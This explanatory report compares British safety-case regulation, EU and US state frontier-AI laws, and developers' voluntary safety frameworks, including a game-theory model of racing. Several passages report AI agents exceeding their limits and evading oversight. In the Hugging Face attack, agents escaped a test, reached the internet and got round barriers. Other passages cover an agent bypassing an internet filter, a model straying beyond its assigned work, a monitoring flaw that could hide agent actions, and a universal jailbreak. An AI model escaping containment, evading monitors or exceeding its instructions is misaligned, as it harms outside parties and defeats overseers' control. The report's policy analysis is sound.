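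The *Edwards* test adds a step to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The company multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, the number of times by which costs may exceed benefits before the excess counts as gross. HSE has no formula for this factor. Its nuclear specialists start from figures it gave the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If the same 20 neighbours are always within range of the explosion, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in it every year. That is the limit for the public, so a factor of 10 seems right. The company should be prepared to spend up to about £1.13 million to eliminate the risk, or half that on a measure that would halve it.

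This calculation leaves out injuries, damage to property and any discounting of future costs. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a similar case, with a rarer explosion, some injuries and older prices, and arrives at about £93,000. Under the checklist, a company cannot use such a calculation to excuse an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering. It also cannot use one to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

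In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at £1 million. It explained that this figure summarises what people will pay for small improvements in safety, on average about £10 each to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The figure does not represent what a particular person's life is worth, or what a court would award to the family.

### How a safety case works

Britain may require operators in its most dangerous industries to go beyond a calculation and submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument must be defensible and specific to a particular context. For instance, a case for running a reactor at one site does not automatically cover another site.

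The operator of a water-cooled nuclear reactor claims that it is safe enough to run. This main claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the reactor will not run out of control if the water boils. The operator might argue that, in this design, steam slows the nuclear reaction, so the power falls without anyone intervening. The evidence would include physics calculations and test measurements. An inspector then looks for gaps, for example by asking whether the calculations hold at low power and what else would stop the accident if the argument turned out to be wrong.

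The type of reactor used at Chernobyl would have failed on this claim. Under certain conditions, the nuclear reaction sped up when its cooling water turned to steam. That produced more heat and therefore more steam, and the reaction could accelerate out of control. HSE said in 2001 that its nuclear inspectorate would not license such a reactor in Great Britain. It prefers inherently safe designs to those that depend on safety equipment or on operators following instructions.

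A company cannot ignore the inspector's questions, because HSE can reject a safety case, ask for a different design or stop further work. But if the company could not carry on its business at all without a particular design, HSE may have to accept the design and concentrate on making it safer, though it expects such situations to be rare. An AI developer might well argue that its business depends on building ever more capable models, but it would be much harder to argue that the business depends on testing them without supervision.

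### OpenAI's version

On 28 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI endorsed part of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developer's software rewards success.) OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers.

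OpenAI's account of its safeguards can be read as the outline of a safety case. The claim would be that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The argument is that several barriers prevent this: restricted permissions, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and a network cut off from outside. For evidence, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), these teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. If OpenAI had written such a case before the July test, it would have had to explain how an agent had already reached the internet in May.

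OpenAI's version is weakest on outside challenge. The company says its own Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may review its decisions. In a pilot review, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Neither organisation has HSE's power to reject a case or stop work.

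### Can the method cope with AI?

HSE could calculate the risk to construction workers because there were records of deaths among a large number of them. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. HSE also warns that a small sample of accidents can mislead, and that a long record may include accidents that happened in different ways. A record of AI incidents would have both problems, because new models soon replace the ones that caused the incidents. The chemical plant in the example ran for 25 years, but an AI safety case might be out of date within months.

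The amount the company must spend depends heavily on the probability of the explosion. If the yearly chance were 1 in a million, the risk to the neighbours would be low, so the disproportion factor would fall from 10 to 2 and the company would need to spend only about £2,300. If it were 1 in 1,000, the risk would be ten times the limit for the public, and HSE would normally not allow it, whatever it cost to make the plant safer. HSE accepts that the inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, but estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than that, so a developer could justify almost any safety budget by choosing which probability to use.

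Another difficulty is that agents with internet access can affect people anywhere, not just those near a particular site. HSE may ask a company to assess the danger to a hypothetical child who never leaves the house nearest its site, and it can advise the local council against building homes there. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations since July about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The developer of an open-weight model would not know whom to inform.

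A regulator must also understand what it is judging. HSE compares a company's design with others it knows to be possible, and in 2001 it used about a quarter of its resources to gather information about risk. An AI regulator would have to build that knowledge while many of the people who have trained frontier models work for the companies it oversees. It could hire some of them and commission outside tests, but it would still depend on developers for access.

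Supporters of AI safety cases can reply that regulators have long dealt with hazards that lack a useful accident record. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its general approach on the one it used for nuclear power stations, where it could not reasonably wait for enough disasters to measure the risk. When HSE cannot estimate how likely a serious harm is, it gives more weight to how bad the harm would be, as it has done with the release of genetically modified organisms. It may construct a credible scenario and act as though the danger were real, for example by assuming that a suspect chemical causes cancer and imposing strict controls. HSE does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that continues to find none.

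Much of this carries over to AI. A developer can assume that a model will try to escape and show that the barriers would hold, without calculating the probability of an attempt. OpenAI already reasons this way about training, saying that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour and so depends heavily on containment. Häggström's demand for proof that a model is safe then becomes a narrower, more testable demand for proof that a particular containment arrangement is safe. The approach works less well after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet, and it fails for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the barriers.

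It also fails if nobody thinks of the right scenario. HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what might go wrong but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they have overlooked something altogether. An engineer can work out what steam will do in a reactor, but the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the agents had a message board. To address ignorance, HSE consults people from many disciplines and exposes its reasoning to criticism early. For AI, that would mean letting outsiders examine a safety case before the training run or test begins.

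Even an excellent safety case would not settle whether a society should want the technology. When HSE examined the risks of nuclear power stations, it considered only the safeguards the stations needed and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the dangers.

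## What must AI developers do by law before any harm occurs?

A British chemical company can break the law by running its plant too dangerously, even if the plant has never hurt anyone. Britain has no such statute for frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' agreement. The European Union and several American states have gone further, with laws that mainly require developers to assess the gravest dangers, publish their plans and report certain incidents. These laws specify much less about how safe a model must be.

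### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Article 53 applies to almost every company that supplies such a model in the EU. The company must keep technical documents ready for the regulator, have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of its training data, and tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. A hospital that builds a chatbot on the model, for example, needs to know the model's limits to manage its own share of the risk.

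Article 55 imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to the public.

A regulator would struggle to apply that definition to each new model, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that mark in about two weeks. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can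 also designate a model that used less computing power, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act also directly requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much it must reduce them.

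A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter must examine four dangers in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and must not go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds that limit. Each company proposes its own limit, whereas HSE publishes upper limits for everyone. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

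Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before then. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest equivalent in AI law to HSE's power to reject a safety case, though HSE can act before a plant opens and the Commission mostly acts once a model is on the market.

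### The American states

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill stricter than SB 53, the law that followed. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, who recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

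Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, what it will do if one has, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight.

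All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own thresholds, whereas HSE's guideline sets a maximum probability for accidents that kill 50 people.

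Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's definitions. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, and will recover its costs from the large developers.

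Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the law's main innovation as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be competent in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

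The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the form the state Senate passed, entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict their notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. METR and Redwood Research had no such legal right of access when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

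Connecticut has a narrower law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as focused on channels for reporting risks inside a company and on protecting whistleblowers. The other laws compare as follows:

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
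| What they must publish | Summary of training data | Basic facts about each new model; large developers also publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What they must report, and how fast | Serious incidents, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
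| Who checks | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

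All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

### One company under four laws

Suppose a Manchester company called Harrow had revenue of $400 million in 2026. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to customers across Europe and the United States. Britain has no frontier AI law, but foreign laws apply to Harrow because of where its customers are.

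In the EU, Harrow has every duty in Articles 53 and 55 because its model is far above the threshold, and the company's size doesn't change that. The Commission could fine it up to €15 million, because the maximum is the higher of that amount and 3 per cent of turnover, which for Harrow is only $12 million.

In the three American states, Harrow is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The states' penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers, so Harrow could ignore these duties without risking the fines in the table.

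If Harrow's revenue rises to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer in all three states in January 2028, even though its model hasn't changed. It must then publish and follow a framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also register with New York and Illinois, and begin yearly audits in Illinois 90 days after it becomes a large developer.

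Harrow could pay at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, an amount it now earns in less than five hours. The EU's maximum fine has risen to about $60 million. If Harrow had trained its model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's rules would still apply in full, but none of the three state laws would.

### Must a developer report an escape during a test?

The attack on Hugging Face started from an internal test, so it is a useful check on what these laws count as an incident. California's SB 53 was already in force at the time. New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, and the definition covers four situations.

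Three of them involve actual harm. One covers death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model, alters it or steals it. Another covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and the third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. None of the three seems to apply to what happened at Hugging Face, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

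A developer must report the remaining situation even if it causes no injury. It arises when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule does not cover behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception, because it designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would evade its own controls. But it could argue that the agents were not deceptive, because using their message board to get round a barrier is different from misleading the people who put it there. It could also deny that the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. That would be harder to argue after an attack on that scale, but SB 53 provides no measure of risk, and the developer is the first to judge it.

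The exception has a sensible purpose. If companies had to report every test that elicited the misbehaviour it was designed to elicit, they would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the wording also covers a test of whether agents will escape, even if they escape into an outside party's network. Lawmakers could have limited the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Reporting deadlines matter too. If the activity that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June was reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the attack was in progress, and a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period also begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying a formal conclusion.

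The EU defines serious incidents more broadly, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the July attack fairly well. But the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The more capable of OpenAI's two models was a research prototype, so it may fall outside the Act. The American laws apply to a frontier model whether or not its developer releases it.

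Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face, because none of the three state laws requires a developer to warn the victim. The section of California's law that Counsel Stack reproduces exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals. Officials may pass a report to other government bodies but are not required to.

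An employee might report the danger instead. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Illinois bill protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who just came across the message board might not qualify, though other whistleblower laws could apply. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

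### How far must a developer reduce the risk?

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to reducing catastrophic risk and then follow it, but the law contains no general duty to make a model safe. Its opening findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", though the operative sections do not require such care.

Since the start of 2026, California has been able to fine a company that breaks its published safety policy. Before then, the company mainly risked embarrassment. California can also fine a company for making a materially false statement about the risks from its AI, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

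However, a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised to stop training at a certain level of danger could raise that level as the model approached it. Critics might complain, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty simply because the new framework was weaker.

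Under Britain's *Edwards* test, OpenAI could hardly have justified leaving its monitoring off in July. Leaving it off violated SB 53 only if OpenAI's framework promised monitoring for such tests. The Commission could argue under Article 55 of the EU AI Act that OpenAI failed to mitigate systemic risk by leaving it off, if the Act covered the models.

An Illinois audit would not close this gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting risk management to proving that it works as intended. An audit is better than relying on a company's word, but the auditor judges whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough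 authority, so a good auditor might expose some weaknesses.

New York originally planned something closer to HSE's approach. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

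### Is transparency a good place to start?

The best defence of these laws is that governments do not yet know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious danger if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose them, while public bodies check their claims.

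Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents the law as a way to learn before regulating more heavily. HSE gathered much of its knowledge over several decades of questioning companies about their safety arrangements. A regulator that had never seen a frontier developer's risk assessments would struggle to say what a good one contains.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest American bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its supporters gained nothing from it. SB 53 at least made published frameworks compulsory, and New York and Illinois then built on it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three states' laws together have moved American rules closer to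 the EU's.

Critics argue that a law modelled on what companies already do will change little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California has no inspectors who visit frontier developers as HSE inspectors visit chemical plants. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them. Illinois has since answered part of the objection about enforcement by requiring audits from 2028.

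The legislature also removed a power that would have let the attorney general update which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if legislators pass them. This process is slow for a technology in which new training methods can make a smaller model as dangerous as last year's largest. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

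Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53 but don't regard it as finished. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could automate AI research. After finishing their work on the study, one of its writers joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. All three organisations have an interest in the study's conclusions. The moves don't make the study wrong, but they show that governments can call on few people who understand frontier AI and have no tie to a developer.

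The evidence from California's first year is thin. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general alleges that the company told his investigators of many more losses of control than it had made public. If he is right, that supports the critics, who doubt that companies will volunteer enough, but it also suggests that a determined attorney general can learn much more by asking questions than a company discloses on its own. Under SB 53's definition, OpenAI may not have had to report most of those losses of control.

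A clearer test will be the first yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which California's Office of Emergency Services must send to the legislature by 1 January 2027. If it contains only a few, legislators should first examine the definition of a critical safety incident.

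## Can AI developers be relied on to restrain themselves?

California can fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks and can change them. Much therefore depends on what developers voluntarily promise, whether they keep those promises, and what they do when a competitor makes none.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

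### From a danger to a decision

A framework starts by listing dangers, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four. AI might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help well-funded teams develop new ones. It might sabotage organisations that rely on it. It might also automate research, including research on AI, which could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

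Anthropic then sets the automation of AI research as a threshold at which its precautions must change. It will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

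Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, a developer would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year to reach the threshold, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic tests its models and publishes its assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months. If a model crosses the threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards. For automated research, it plans to log every critical activity in AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

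Finally, at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together whether to proceed. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

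OpenAI's version has two capability levels, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability, for example in hacking, until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out.

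Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, so it used its judgement when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in the spring.

### Can anyone tell when a model crosses the line?

The procedure fails if the tests cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was too good at hacking for any of the company's tests to measure. The model also scored roughly at the level below which Anthropic ruled out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, the company then surveyed 16 of its own employees, who thought the model probably couldn't do that job. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that such assessments are "more subjective than we would like", and published a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

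OpenAI had a similar problem the same day with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could not rule out that the model had High capability in hacking, so it treated the model as though it did. That is a better response to an unclear result, because it puts the burden of the uncertainty on the developer.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April and took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not test the final version properly, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could.

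Anthropic's policy provides for reviews by outsiders with no financial interest in the company, but requires one only if a Risk Report covers models over the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it has followed its procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

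### What Anthropic removed in February

Until this year, Anthropic promised more. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February. Anthropic now has two lists of measures, those it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

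Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This resembles a safety case, except that no regulator can reject the argument.

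Anthropic still promises to delay models over the automated-research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have shown that their own risks are contained and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

The first situation can't arise in a close race, and the second can't arise if even one rival is careless. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises are therefore likely to lapse when a delay would be most valuable. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

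GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. Anthropic's changes also bring some gains. It must now acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous, and it must show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. But when a company withdraws its firmest promise before having to sacrifice much to keep it, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next one.

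The withdrawal may not count as a change under California law, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses the state's requirements in a separate compliance document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic therefore has one submission for the law and another that sets out its real policy.

### Scoring earlier promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, covering areas such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on these commitments to assess the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting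 their models' trained parameters from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would score zero for it, so the results are better evidence of how open companies are than of how they behave.

Governments obtained a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. That promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rewrite.

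In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul AI summit on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies set no numerical limit on risk and did not say what capability would make them stop development.

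The comparison with aviation or nuclear power is harsh for such a young industry, and a good document can go unread. Both studies also predate Anthropic's rewrite and the attack on Hugging Face. Companies' actions in 2026, when stopping was expensive, are a more direct test of their restraint.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers' record before August is poor. OpenAI kept testing despite the warnings in May and June, until its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had smaller incidents, in which its models got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

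On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have a Critical capability in hacking. The company had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

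OpenAI says it applied the framework to Astra, and the framework's text supports this. The framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical capability, and a pause gave the company time to build them. That rule does less to explain OpenAI's response to the attack, which the company worked out only after the damage was done.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its policy promises a delay in two situations, and neither applied, so the company made the decision after the event.

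In late September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then suspended all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI might have stopped the one run because of the rule on severe alerts it adopted after the July attack, but the wider halt went beyond that rule.

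OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned work. thezvi, in *AI #188*, attributes the decision to alignment failures. The decision fits the framework's ban on releasing highly capable models before their risks are under control, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*, so it lost weeks by shelving the earlier version but kept its place in the market.

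These decisions to pause are evidence of restraint, because companies that cared only about speed would not have stopped their most valuable work, even briefly. But nearly all of the pauses followed an incident or a failed test, each company chose how long to wait, and nobody outside the company could have made it wait longer.

### Why neither developer stops first

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos shows how little one company can achieve alone. Within weeks, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which Transformer describes as similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to the whole model.

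An invented example shows the incentives. Two developers, North and South, compete for profits of $100 billion. If they move at the same speed they get $50 billion each, but if only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Accidents also cost them money, because an AI disaster would damage the whole industry. Each expects to lose $5 billion if both slow down, $20 billion if one races and $35 billion if both do. Subtracting the losses from the profits gives these results, in billions of dollars:

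| | South slows down | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North slows down** | North 45, South 45 | North 0, South 60 |
| **North races** | North 60, South 0 | North 15, South 15 |

North makes more money by racing, whatever South does. If South slows down, North makes $60 billion by racing instead of $45 billion, and if South races, North makes $15 billion instead of nothing. South reasons the same way, so they both race and make $15 billion each, although they could have made $45 billion each by slowing down together.

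A promise does not solve this, since each company gains by breaking it. Verification alone does not solve it either, because North would still prefer to race even if it knew that South had slowed down. A penalty for racing would work if it exceeded $15 billion. With a fine of $20 billion, a company that raced alone would get $40 billion instead of $60 billion, and slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company did. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to change either company's choice.

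The result changes if the companies fear accidents more. Suppose each expects accidents to cost it $40 billion if one company races and $60 billion if both do. Racing alone then leaves a company with $40 billion, less than the $45 billion it would get if both slowed down. But a company that slows down alone loses $20 billion, while one that joins the race loses only $10 billion. Each now wants to slow down as long as the other does, so reliable information about the other's conduct could be enough for both to slow down.

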